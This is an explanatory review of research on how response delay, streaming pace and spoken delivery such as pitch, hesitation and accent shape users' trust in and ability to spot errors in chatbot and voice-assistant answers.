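# How Response Speed and Spoken Delivery Affect Trust in the Accuracy of AI Answers

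## Trust, speed and voice as they are defined and measured

People mostly question AI systems by typing to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and reading the reply, or by speaking to a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa and hearing it. They then have to decide whether the answer is right, often on a subject they know little about. Psychologists and computer scientists study how much that decision depends on things other than the answer's content, such as the length of the wait or the sound of the voice.

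Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, asked UK-based participants to judge answers to general questions, such as what to do if you meet a wolf. One version of the wolf answer correctly advised making loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing you. The content was the same whether participants read it on a mock Wikipedia page, watched a screen recording of ChatGPT typing it out, or watched a video of an Alexa speaker saying it aloud. Readers can look back at the advice and see that the reason doesn't fit it, but listeners have to notice this while Alexa keeps talking.

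Whether listeners trust an answer more than readers do depends a good deal on what "trust" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different things they measure.

### What people believe and what they do

Trust in the strict sense is an attitude, the user's belief that a system's answers are accurate or dependable. Researchers usually measure it by asking users. Anderl and colleagues had participants rate, on a 7-point scale, how trustworthy they found information from Wikipedia, ChatGPT or Alexa. This rating measures people's general opinion of a source. Credibility concerns a particular message, so the same participants also rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

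Participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source, but they found individual answers more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant delivered them. So a survey on whether people trust voice assistants can give the opposite result from an experiment on whether they believe an assistant's answers.

Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user accepts an answer, acts on it, checks it or rejects it. Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which online crowdworkers each saw or heard a system's answers to 40 questions and had to accept or reject every one. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting. The questions were chosen so that the system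 was right exactly half the time, and the paper reports acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Most people would probably not put up with a product that was wrong that often, and the game did not reward looking an answer up, so the raw acceptance rates should not carry over to daily life, though comparisons between conditions are more likely to.

The same experiment shows the risk of relying on opinions alone. Six of the seven groups got more than a bare answer. In those six, at least 80% of people called the responses helpful, with little difference between most of the groups, but their share of correct decisions ranged from 68.1% to 77.6%.

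Chat logs offer a third kind of evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify the user's next message after each of 489,283 chatbot answers. If the chatbot says that applications close on Friday, "Where does it say that?" counts as checking, "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging, and moving on counts as accepting. The logs come from real users with real questions, which paid experiments cannot match. But they don't record clicks on sources or searches in another window, so a user who looked up the date, found it correct and moved on would be counted as accepting. The researchers also did not test whether the answers were accurate, so their results cannot separate justified acceptance from overreliance.

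Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a system is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. González and colleagues adjusted their model's confidence scores to bring them closer to its accuracy, then had the system state them aloud ("I am 37 percent confident"). Users' trust is also called well calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's accuracy.

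### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discernment is how well a user tells accurate answers from inaccurate ones. High trust does not show discernment, because a person who believes everything will accept the wrong answers along with the right ones.

Researchers commonly measure how well people tell accurate information from inaccurate information by subtracting their ratings of false items from their ratings of true ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, did this with average accuracy ratings, pooling 303 results from experiments on news headlines. They measured general scepticism separately, by comparing how far ratings of true items fell below the top of the scale with how far ratings of false items sat above the bottom. Anderl and colleagues apply the same method to AI answers, comparing the credibility gap between accurate and flawed answers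 when they appear on a page, are typed by a chatbot or are spoken aloud.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that the gap between mean ratings of true and false news also depends on how people use the scale. When Higham moved from a Canadian university, where essays averaged about 70%, to a British one, where 62% is more typical, he had to lower his marks even though his opinion of which essays were good hadn't changed. The researchers modelled raters with a fixed ability to separate true from false news and shifted only the boundaries between the points of a 7-point scale. The gap was about 1.0 for raters who spread their answers across the scale and 2.18 for those who mostly used 1s and 7s.

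This does not invalidate the research that uses ratings. Where Pfänder and Altay had the raw data, their main findings held up under the alternative that Higham and colleagues prefer. Still, if listeners and readers show different gaps, the difference could in principle come from a voice moving people's ratings towards the ends of the scale.

The alternative is signal detection theory. Suppose every answer gives the user some degree of conviction that it is right. Right answers produce more conviction on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the user accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. Two numbers then describe the user. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, and it measures discernment:

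d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(40%) is about −0.25. A d′ of zero means that the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The second number, c, gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

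A negative c means that a person leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to people who receive advice from an AI, with the usual simplifying assumption that the two curves are equally wide. Three invented users illustrate the formulas.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
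|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Ben | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Cleo | 95% | 54% | 1.54 | −0.87 |

Ben accepts as many right answers as Ada but lets through more errors, and is plainly worse at telling them apart. Cleo accepts more of everything. Cleo is more trusting than Ada and falls for more wrong answers, but is no worse at telling them apart. (Plain subtraction of the percentages would have missed this, since it gives Ada a gap of 50 points and Cleo one of 41.)

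Whether Cleo's leniency is a mistake depends on how accurate the assistant is and how serious an error would be. If the assistant is right 80 times in 100, Ada makes the correct call on 84 answers and Cleo on 85. If it is right only half the time, Ada makes 75 correct calls and Cleo 70 or 71. Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model: leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-trusting users as having a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexively suspicious users as having one too strict. The same listener should therefore apply a stricter threshold to a drug dose than to a film date.

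Some researchers count catching an error, rather than accepting a right answer, as the success, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Tests also often contain few errors, so a listener may well accept every one, which makes z infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding one half to the count and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

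### The parts of a delay

Latency is the time between the end of a user's request and the answer. Chatbots write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and most of them stream, meaning that they show the text as they generate it. Latency can therefore be measured to the start or the end of a streamed answer. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) separates the time to first token, the time between tokens and the time to last token. It gives typical reading speed as about six tokens a second.

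In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied only the wait before the text began. Participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token, after which the text always streamed at 25 tokens a second. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes 12 seconds to appear, for a total of 14, 21 or 32 seconds. Someone reading six tokens a second would need 50 seconds to read it and would never catch up with the text, so only the initial wait would delay them.

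Definitions of that initial wait differ. Agrawal and colleagues measure it from when the request arrives at the system, whereas Tan and colleagues measure it from when the user submits the prompt until the first token appears on screen. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, so *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, adds a time to first visible token. For these models, it can be tens of seconds longer than the ordinary time to first token, and it is the wait that users notice.

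In *ELEVATE* (2026), a virtual tutor that talks, the language model writes a sentence and a second program turns it into audio before playback can begin. The relevant wait is the time until the first stretch of audio is ready, and the developers track the playing time of each stretch separately. Listeners can't skim speech, so a voice assistant can start answering sooner than a chatbot and still finish much later. "A fast spoken answer" may mean a short wait beforehand or quick speech, and experiments on one are weak evidence about the other.

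"Fluency" also has two meanings. Speech fluency is how well a speaker talks without hesitations, repairs or filled pauses such as "um". Prosody, a related property, is the pitch, loudness, pace and pausing of speech. Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to take in. Anderl and colleagues measured it by asking how comprehensible, clear, easy and effortful the information was. Their participants found the same content easier to take in as text than when Alexa spoke it, so a voice that never stumbles can still be harder to process than text. Since people tend to give more credit to messages that feel easy, the two kinds of fluency can have opposite effects on belief.

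### Why delivery might change belief

The broadest theory comes from media research. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) argues that a medium's modality, agency, interactivity and navigability provide cues that trigger rules of thumb about credibility. For example, a humanlike voice may prompt people to treat a device as a social being, while a machine-like interface may prompt them to think that machines are objective and unbiased. The model explains how delivery could affect credibility when the content stays the same, but it includes so many rules of thumb with opposing effects that it seldom predicts whether speech will raise or lower belief. More specific accounts do make predictions, some of which conflict.

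Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, describe two opposing interpretations of response speed. Quick answers may suggest competence. The designers of compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, expected faster responses to seem more fluent or reliable. A delay may instead suggest effort, much as people rate a poem more highly when told it took longer to write. Similarly, in the labor illusion, customers value a service more when they can watch it working. Experiments by Efendić and colleagues (2020), which Chen and colleagues summarise, offer a way to reconcile the two interpretations: people take slowness as a sign of effort in an algorithm, but they think prediction is easy for a machine, so they don't give it credit for the effort. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that people take a pause as deliberation when the task seems complex and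 as failure when a quick fact would do. If so, a pause before saying how many bones the human body has should hurt trust in an assistant, while the same pause before career advice might help. A wait can also simply annoy people, in which case they will ask fewer follow-up questions without thinking any worse of the answer.

In one account of how voice affects trust, people generally assume that the other party in a conversation is trying to tell the truth, and they may extend that assumption to a talking device because of social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. The simplest version predicts more belief in right and wrong answers alike, which in signal-detection terms is a lower c and an unchanged d′. If listeners also stop scrutinising a pleasant partner's answers, they become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and d′ drops too.

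The other account relies on the transience of speech rather than on social feeling. According to González and colleagues, spoken information continues whether or not the listener keeps up, whereas a reader can go back and dwell on a point, and hearing a passage again may help less than rereading it. A single hearing does little harm when an answer is accurate, but it makes it hard to compare the two halves of the wolf answer, which is the only way to catch its error. Speech should therefore mainly impair the detection of errors, lowering d′.

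The typing chatbot helps distinguish these accounts because its text stays on the screen, like an encyclopedia entry, but arrives as a turn in a conversation. If transience alone explains why people miss the flaw in the wolf answer, those who watch ChatGPT type should spot it about as often as those who read the encyclopedia page. If the conversational manner makes people less critical, they should miss it more often, even though they can reread the text.

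## What listeners infer from pace, pitch and hesitation

Pauses and tone of voice affect belief partly because, in people, they often reflect how sure the speaker is. If a friend immediately answers "Bern" when asked for the capital of Switzerland, few people would check. If the friend waits four seconds and says "um, Bern?" with rising pitch, most would at least wonder whether the same answer was right. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how speakers reveal doubt and how well listeners detect it.

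### How unsure speakers answer

Most of these experiments build on a method that Hart introduced in 1965 to measure the "feeling of knowing", a person's sense that they know something even if they can't recall it right then. Smith and Clark (1993) used it to study how people talk when they answer questions. Krahmer and Swerts ran a Dutch version for their 2005 paper, *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*. Speakers first answered factual questions aloud, such as who wrote *Faust*. They then rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer to each question in a multiple-choice test, and finally they took the test. For each question, the researchers then have a recording of the reply, the speaker's confidence rating, and some evidence of what the speaker knew.

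Smith and Clark found that unsure speakers delayed longer, used more fillers such as "um", ended with a rising pitch, and added hedges such as "I guess". Krahmer and Swerts found similar signs in 20 adults who answered 40 questions each, and on video they also saw eyebrow movements and what they call "funny faces". In 21 children aged seven and eight, the differences between sure and unsure answers were smaller and less often significant, so some of these signs seem to develop with age.

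Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated Smith and Clark's experiment, then played the recorded replies to other people, who judged whether the speaker knew the answer. When a speaker had given an answer, a longer delay or a rising pitch made listeners think the speaker was less likely to know it. When the speaker had given no answer, a longer delay had the opposite effect. That makes sense, since someone who takes five seconds to say "I don't know" is probably trying to recall something half-remembered. Listeners seem to hear a delay as a search of memory, and they interpret it differently depending on whether the speaker then gives an answer.

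### How much the signs reveal

A speaker's tone can show whether an answer is right only if speakers judge their own knowledge well and their voices reflect that judgement. *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (Pon-Barry and Shieber, 2011) measured both. Twenty native English speakers each completed 30 sentences aloud by choosing from options on a screen, and rated their own certainty from 1 to 5. Some sentences were about public transport in Boston, and others had a missing vocabulary word. Five listeners, who had seen neither the questions nor the options, rated how certain each of the 600 recordings sounded.

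In 73% of cases, speakers felt certain and were right, or felt uncertain and were wrong. In 64%, they sounded as certain or uncertain as they felt. If these two kinds of mismatch are unrelated, a listener who took every sure-sounding sentence to be right and every unsure-sounding one to be wrong would judge correctly about 56% of the time, only a little better than chance.

Listeners also mostly overestimated the speakers' certainty, rating it 3.5 on average, while speakers rated their own 2.6. They rated 41% of the recordings more than a point above the speaker's own rating, and only 8% more than a point below it. Pon-Barry and Shieber noticed that some people talked like radio broadcasters and sounded very certain however unsure they felt. But speakers read their sentences at a beep 1.5 seconds after the options appeared, so the delay before an answer had little room to vary. That delay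 had been a useful cue for Brennan and Williams's listeners.

Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, recorded speakers without an audience, so that they had no reason to put on a confident or modest tone. Forty people sat alone and saw a made-up word, such as "bazin", for 16 milliseconds. They said aloud which of two words it had been and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The pitch of confident replies tended to rise and then fall, while that of doubtful replies tended to fall and then rise. Confident replies were also louder. When the researchers separated confidence from accuracy, loudness varied with whether the reply was right, while the pitch at the end of the word varied only with how sure the speaker felt.

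The researchers then gave a computer program the pitch, loudness and length of each reply and had it guess whether the reply was right. The program scored 54.5% overall and 60.2% for replies in which the speaker was fully confident, where guessing would give about 50%. If these scores are the share of right and wrong replies that the program sorted correctly (the researchers' measure is slightly different), they correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 and 0.5. Ada, the more careful of the invented users in the previous section, had a d′ of 1.53. Each reply was a single two-syllable word, and a whole sentence might reveal more. But the speakers were also sincere and had no one to impress, and Goupil and Aucouturier leave open whether human listeners can pick up the same cues. A person's delivery is evidence of whether they are right, but it seems to be weak evidence.

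### What makes a voice sound sure

In *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker are associated*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) studied what listeners expect doubt to sound like. Actors asked to sound doubtful may produce a stereotype, so the researchers used a computer to vary the pitch, loudness and length of made-up words at random. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of these words and chose the version in each pair that sounded more certain. In another session, a week apart, they chose the version that sounded more dishonest. The researchers subtracted the average of the rejected versions from the average of the chosen ones to find the pattern that listeners associate with certainty, whether or not they could describe it.

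Words sounded more certain when they were quick, began loudly and fell in pitch. A steady pitch helped too. The pattern for honesty was almost identical, so a speaker who sounds doubtful also tends to sound dishonest. Average pitch made no difference. Goupil and colleagues suggest that listeners use average pitch mostly to judge lasting traits such as dominance, and changes in pitch to judge the speaker's attitude to what they are saying.

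These impressions are fairly inconsistent when based on a single word. The researchers repeated a tenth of the pairs without telling the listeners, who gave the same verdict both times in only about 70% of cases for certainty and 66% for honesty. The impressions also depend on what listeners believe about the speaker. When the researchers applied the patterns to new words, they told one group of listeners that the speakers had been doing a task of varying difficulty, and another that the speakers had been playing a deceitful game of poker. The first group heard certainty in the words given the certain-sounding pattern. Listeners in the poker group disagreed about who was lying, presumably because a confident tone in poker may be a bluff. Users who know that an assistant always sounds sure could therefore, in principle, learn to ignore its tone.

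Hesitation also affects whether listeners think a statement is true, which is what an assistant's users mostly care about. *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* (2020) reports experiments in which people heard sentences with and without hesitations, and the hesitations changed their judgements of whether the sentences were true. Fluent sentences that ended on a rising pitch had a similar effect, which suggests that listeners were reasoning about how sure the speaker was, rather than just finding hesitant sentences harder to process. The effect was limited to the sentences that had the hesitation or the rise, so listeners did not simply lose trust in everything the speaker said.

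If hesitations lowered belief by making a sentence harder to take in, they would do so whether a person or a machine was talking. But if listeners are reasoning about what the speaker knows, the effect should depend on whether they think the speaker can be unsure.

### Speed and persuasion

The best-known rule about delivery is that fast talkers seem competent. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence, including experiments from 1969 and 1976 in which arguments spoken faster seemed more credible and persuaded more people. Goupil and colleagues also found that listeners heard words spoken faster as more certain. According to the review, louder speech and more varied volume make a speaker more persuasive too.

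Speech that persuades listeners doesn't necessarily make the speaker sound knowledgeable, however. Fast speech might persuade because the speaker seems to know the subject, or because listeners have less time to think of objections. The second possibility would be worse for an assistant's users, because it would make errors harder to catch even for people who are not impressed by the voice. Sounding more confident doesn't always make a speaker more convincing either. Stokes and colleagues cite work from 1971 in which arguments made with moderate confidence persuaded people more than arguments made with very low or very high confidence, and work from 2009 in which moderately confident statements seemed more credible.

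Speed is also an unreliable sign of confidence. Goupil and Aucouturier found that speakers took longer to say a word when they were sure of it, the opposite of what listeners expect and of what most earlier studies had found. They attribute this to the task, which was done under time pressure, and conclude that speech rate may not be a stable sign of how reliable a speaker is.

Whether a fast response is a good sign depends on the trade-off between speed and accuracy in the task. Goupil and Aucouturier cite two experiments, by Koriat and Ackerman (2010) and by Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012), in which observers could judge other people's confidence from their response times only if they had done the task themselves. A teacher who has solved a sum can tell whether a pupil's ten-second pause is long. Users have never answered questions as a language model, so they lack this basis for judging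 whether an assistant's two-second pause is long.

### Synthetic voices

Listeners also apply these habits to machines. Kirkland and colleagues (2022) varied the speech rate, pitch and filled pauses of a synthetic voice. According to Stokes and colleagues' review, the voice sounded more confident when it was faster and lower, and the features that make people sound confident had the same effects in synthetic speech. The effect of lower pitch conflicts with Goupil and colleagues' finding that average pitch doesn't matter, though Goupil and colleagues used made-up words, which are very different material from Kirkland and colleagues' synthetic speech. Studies of human speakers also have conflicting results on pitch. Stokes and colleagues list some in which confident people spoke lower and another in which they spoke higher.

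*Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach* (Becker, Doyle and Edwards, 2022) collects further results on synthetic voices. Human-like hesitations, and changes in pronunciation and vocal effort, make both English and German voices sound uncertain. Words such as "well" and "right" have a stronger effect than prosody, and the two together have the strongest. Voices with these signs of doubt seemed no less natural than voices without them, so a designer can make a voice sound either sure or unsure without making it sound odd.

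A synthetic voice that only adds an occasional "um" reproduces a small part of what people do when they hesitate. In *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to detect hesitancy in recorded interviews. They warn against reducing hesitancy to a single filler or pause, and list other signs including slow responses, lengthened sounds, repairs, a quieter or unsteady voice and a more variable pitch. A speaker's delivery can also show which part of a sentence they doubt. Over 90% of the time, Pon-Barry and Shieber could work out from a recording which of two phrases the speaker was unsure about. If a synthetic voice hesitates before the wrong word, listeners may doubt the wrong part of the answer.

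Designers can also choose a voice's accent. In a 2024 study, 199 native speakers of American English recruited at the University of California, Davis, listened to search results in eight neural voices from Amazon's Polly service, four American and four British. Each listener heard eight answers once, half of them containing errors, and rated them from 1 to 100. Listeners rated accurate answers 12 points higher for accuracy than flawed ones when the voice was American, but only 8 points higher when it was British, which suggests that the British voices made people a little less discerning. Listeners who rarely or never used voice assistants also rated the British answers about 4 points higher for accuracy and believability than the American ones, while regular users showed no difference.

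These effects are small. The gap narrowed in only one of eight ratings, and that result barely reached statistical significance. Research on human accents does little to show whether the result is real. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) found that Americans judged trivia statements less true when they heard them in a foreign accent, but later experiments with Swiss French and Spanish listeners found no such effect. The difference between regular and occasional users may mean that some effects of a voice wear off as people get used to it, but it could equally come from the kind of person who buys a smart speaker.

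Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) and Penn State University had 401 people online ask a voice assistant questions such as who should not get the COVID-19 vaccine, and the assistant replied with false claims. Its voice was either extroverted, meaning higher, faster and louder, or introverted. Sundar, one of the researchers, says in NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* that they expected people to believe misinformation more readily from a voice with a personality like their own. Instead, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said afterwards that they would get vaccinated, and 25 of these had heard a matching voice. Half of the unvaccinated people who heard a matching voice changed their minds. These figures imply that about 50 people heard a matching voice and 58 did not, and that only 28% of the 58 changed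 their minds.

Sundar's explanation is that people process a message more carefully when it comes from a voice like theirs, and so notice the attempt to persuade them. That is possible, but the researchers had predicted the reverse, and they call for replication before anyone applies the findings. The control group differed only in how participants got their voice, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds after hearing accurate answers or being asked again. People's stated intention to get vaccinated is also an indirect measure of whether they spotted the false claims.

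Newer systems process speech directly instead of first turning it into text, so they can respond to how a user sounds. *Walk a Mile in My Voice* used such a model and altered the accent and apparent gender of the user's voice while keeping the AI's words the same. Participants still heard differences in how helpful and respectful the AI was, and attributed them to the accent or gender of the voice. The 24 people who took part in conversations with an altered voice trusted the AI more than the 19 who watched recordings of the same conversations, but the groups were too small to estimate the size of that difference reliably. The experiments also did not vary pace or pauses, so they cannot show whether Kirkland and colleagues' findings hold for the latest voices.

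### Why the signs can mislead when a machine speaks

Human speakers hesitate for reasons connected to the answer. Retrieving a half-forgotten name takes time and effort, and the effort affects the voice. Barr, in *Trouble in Mind*, compares hesitations and intonation to gestures that give listeners some insight into the speaker's mind. Goupil and Aucouturier go further and call these cues natural signs, because their speakers produced them while alone in a room.

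Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that "uh" and "um" are signals speakers use to comment on their own performance, and that "um" announces a longer delay than "uh" does. Krahmer and Swerts mention another motive for sounding unsure, which is that the speaker loses less face if the answer proves wrong. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* cites earlier research that found speakers hesitate less when they can see their listener, which suggests that hesitations don't come only from the strain of remembering. People can also fake confidence. But whether an honest speaker says "um" deliberately or involuntarily, a listener can infer much the same thing, that the speaker has noticed a gap in their own knowledge.

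A typical speech synthesizer receives the words a language model has written, usually with no information about how likely they are to be true. It will wrongly say that the capital of Australia is Sydney in the same fluent, falling tone it uses to say that the capital of Switzerland is Bern. If the designers add an "um" to make it sound friendlier, the "um" will appear in right and wrong answers alike. A synthesizer that learned to hesitate from recordings of people may do so where people usually hesitate, such as before rare names, but the language model may be reliable on names that people find hard to say.

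The pause before the answer has a similar problem. Its length depends on things like server load and the length of the first sentence. A reasoning model may well take longer on harder questions, in which case the delay would carry some information, but users can't tell from the silence alone whether the question was hard or the connection was slow.

A model that generates speech directly, without a separate program to read out its text, could in principle do better. The same network would produce both the words and the tone, so its uncertainty about the words might affect the tone. This isn't guaranteed, especially if its developers trained it to sound smooth.

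According to Becker and colleagues, most synthetic voices lack the marks of doubt that fill ordinary speech, and listeners take this as a sign of competence. In signal-detection terms, a voice that always sounds sure raises a listener's confidence in every answer by the same amount. Suppose it adds half a standard deviation for Ada, who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when she reads them. She would now accept 96% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Her d′ would still be 1.53, but she would accept 50% more wrong answers.

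Adding hesitations at random would not fix this. If a random half of answers contained an "um" that lowered Ada's conviction by one standard deviation, she would accept fewer errors but also reject many correct answers, and her d′ would drop from 1.53 to about 1.36. Hesitations would help her only if the assistant hesitated more often when it was more likely to be wrong, which is what researchers try to achieve with voices designed to convey uncertainty.

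## Laboratory experiments on the wait for a written answer

A written answer has no tone of voice, so the wait before it is one of the few features of its delivery that a reader can interpret. Designers of search engines long assumed that waiting only does harm. *Slow Search*, by Teevan, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, cites research in which even slightly slower results seemed much worse to users and made them less engaged. Two laboratory findings complicate that view and seem at first to contradict each other. People can value an online service more when they have to wait for it, but they trust a prediction less when an algorithm was slow to make it.

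### Visible work and unexplained slowness

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, copied the interface of a popular travel website and had 266 people use it to search for the same trip. Some got their results at once, and the others waited between 10 and 60 seconds while a progress bar filled. For about half of those who waited, the screen also showed the sites that the service was supposedly searching and the fares as they came in. Everyone then saw the same flights at the same prices and rated the service on a seven-point scale, which combined questions about its quality, whether they would use it and what they would pay. The average rating was 5.36 among people who saw the sites and fares during the wait and 4.96 among those who saw only the progress bar.

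In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

People responded to the display, and the wait itself did not raise their ratings. In the first experiment, ratings drifted down as the wait grew, with or without the display. Chen and colleagues report that in a later experiment, the number of sites the service actually searched made no difference to how much people valued it. Buell and Norton attribute the effect of the display to reciprocity, in which customers feel that a firm has made an effort for them and want to give something back. Reciprocity gives people a reason to like a service or pay more for it, but little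 reason to believe its answers.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, asked directly about accuracy in seven studies with 1,928 people. In a typical study, participants imagined that they were sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or an algorithm about how many boxes of a product would sell. They read that the prediction had come "immediately", for example, or "after a long pause". In the third study, participants rated the accuracy of a colleague's prediction 4.85 out of 7 if it was slow and 3.34 if it was quick. They rated the algorithm's prediction 4.69 if it was slow and 4.91 if it was quick. Slowness therefore lowered the algorithm's rating, but only by about a seventh as much as it raised the colleague's.

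Efendić and colleagues also asked participants how hard it is to predict sales. About 81% of those asked about people said it was difficult for them, and 79% of those asked about algorithms said it was easy for them. This fits the earlier explanation that people give a machine no credit for effort on an easy task, but it does not explain why they trust a slow algorithm less. The researchers suggest that people may suspect a bug, but they did not test this.

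In the last study, 200 people saw real predictions for 12 English football matches. Each prediction was randomly given a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. Participants chose three predictions to bet on and earned 5p for each that came true. Of the 600 choices, 63.5% went to quick predictions, even though the response times had nothing to do with which team would win. Americans, who knew less about the league, favoured quick predictions more often (67.6%) than British participants did (59.3%). This fits the idea that people rely on speed most when they can't judge the content, although Americans and Britons may differ in other ways too.

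Participants in these studies read that a prediction had taken a long time rather than waiting for it themselves. This isolates what they infer from slowness, but it leaves out boredom, irritation and the possibility that they would not have noticed the delay.

The conflict with Buell and Norton is smaller when similar conditions are compared. Efendić and colleagues did not explain why their algorithm was slow, and people trusted it less. Buell and Norton's progress bar did not explain the wait either, and most people who saw it preferred the instant site. People valued the travel site more when it explained what the time was for. Chatbots fall between these cases, because some show a label or a summary of their working while the user waits, and others show only a cursor.

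### Two, nine and twenty seconds

Tan and colleagues used a cursor to show the wait. They recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month and gave them a chat window much like ChatGPT's. It ran GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Half the participants did three writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a product aimed at teachers or supplying the missing middle of an article. The other half did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

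Each person waited the same length of time before every answer, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The server created the longer waits by delaying the text from the same model, so the slower answers involved no extra computing and any credit they received was for the delay.

At the end, participants rated the assistant on seven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Participants who had waited 2 seconds for each answer rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who had waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who had waited 20. Usefulness ratings were higher in the 9-second group (6.44) than in the 2-second group (6.19), and the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either. The wait did not detectably affect how clear or relevant the answers seemed, how well the assistant seemed to have understood the task, or whether it had met expectations.

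The length of the wait also made no detectable difference to trust. Participants rated the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant", and the average in every group fell between 5.80 and 6.19. Neuroscience News' press summary, *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems, and Tan and colleagues raise the same possibility when they discuss ethics. This is a conjecture based on the ratings of thoughtfulness. Participants who thought the slower assistant more considered did not report trusting it more.

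Even the gain in thoughtfulness is modest, a third of a point on a scale where most people were already near the top. If the wait had no effect and the seven ratings were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one would look significant. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by seven, which leaves thoughtfulness (p = .007) just under the usual limit of .05 and puts usefulness (p = .028) above it. So the rise in thoughtfulness is probably real, but the peak in usefulness at nine seconds, which Tan and colleagues describe as part of a "sweet spot", needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

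The logs show that people sent about as many prompts and copied text about as often however long they waited. The number of prompts did vary with the task, averaging 6.2 for people who were writing and 5.1 for people who were giving advice.

These results don't show whether waiting makes people better or worse at catching mistakes. The researchers planted no errors in the answers, and a slogan can't be factually wrong. A participant who found the slower assistant more thoughtful might have relaxed and read less carefully, or read more carefully because the answer seemed to deserve it, and the ratings would be the same either way.

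Many participants did not notice the wait. Asked afterwards, 27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group said they had noticed a delay. Efendić and colleagues instead described the delay in a sentence on the screen next to the prediction, which is much harder to miss. A real wait may often have a weaker effect for that reason alone.

Tan and colleagues kept the pace of the text constant, but pace can affect judgement too. In one of two experiments on pace that Chen and colleagues review, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed people the same texts at different speeds. They expected speed not to affect how good the writing seemed, but found a small effect. Ratings were highest at a pace slightly faster than average reading speed, which people also found most comfortable. Tan and colleagues' text always appeared much faster than people read, so none of their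 participants saw it at the highest-rated pace.

Jin and Gong (2026) compared text that appeared word by word with text that appeared line by line. People accepted the word-by-word version more readily because they felt more immersed in it, but the advantage was smaller when they needed to understand the content. This is reassuring because people who need to understand an answer are also more likely to check it. Still, a display that makes people accept the same text more readily will presumably make them accept some wrong answers too.

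### Thought or malfunction

People readily infer effort from time. Székely and Michael (2023) measured how much mental effort 462 people thought another agent was making. The agent seemed to make more effort when it took longer, while the speed and length of its movements had no consistent effect. Whether people count this effort in the answer's favour varies.

Among Tan and colleagues' participants, 140 noticed a delay and described how it affected them. Nearly half said it made little or no difference. About 31% took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% wondered about a technical problem. One participant who waited 20 seconds for advice said the time "made me question if my internet cut off". Only 7% called the delays frustrating, disruptive or a cause of anxiety, though these complaints increased with longer waits. Worries about reliability were most common in the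 longest waits and the advice tasks.

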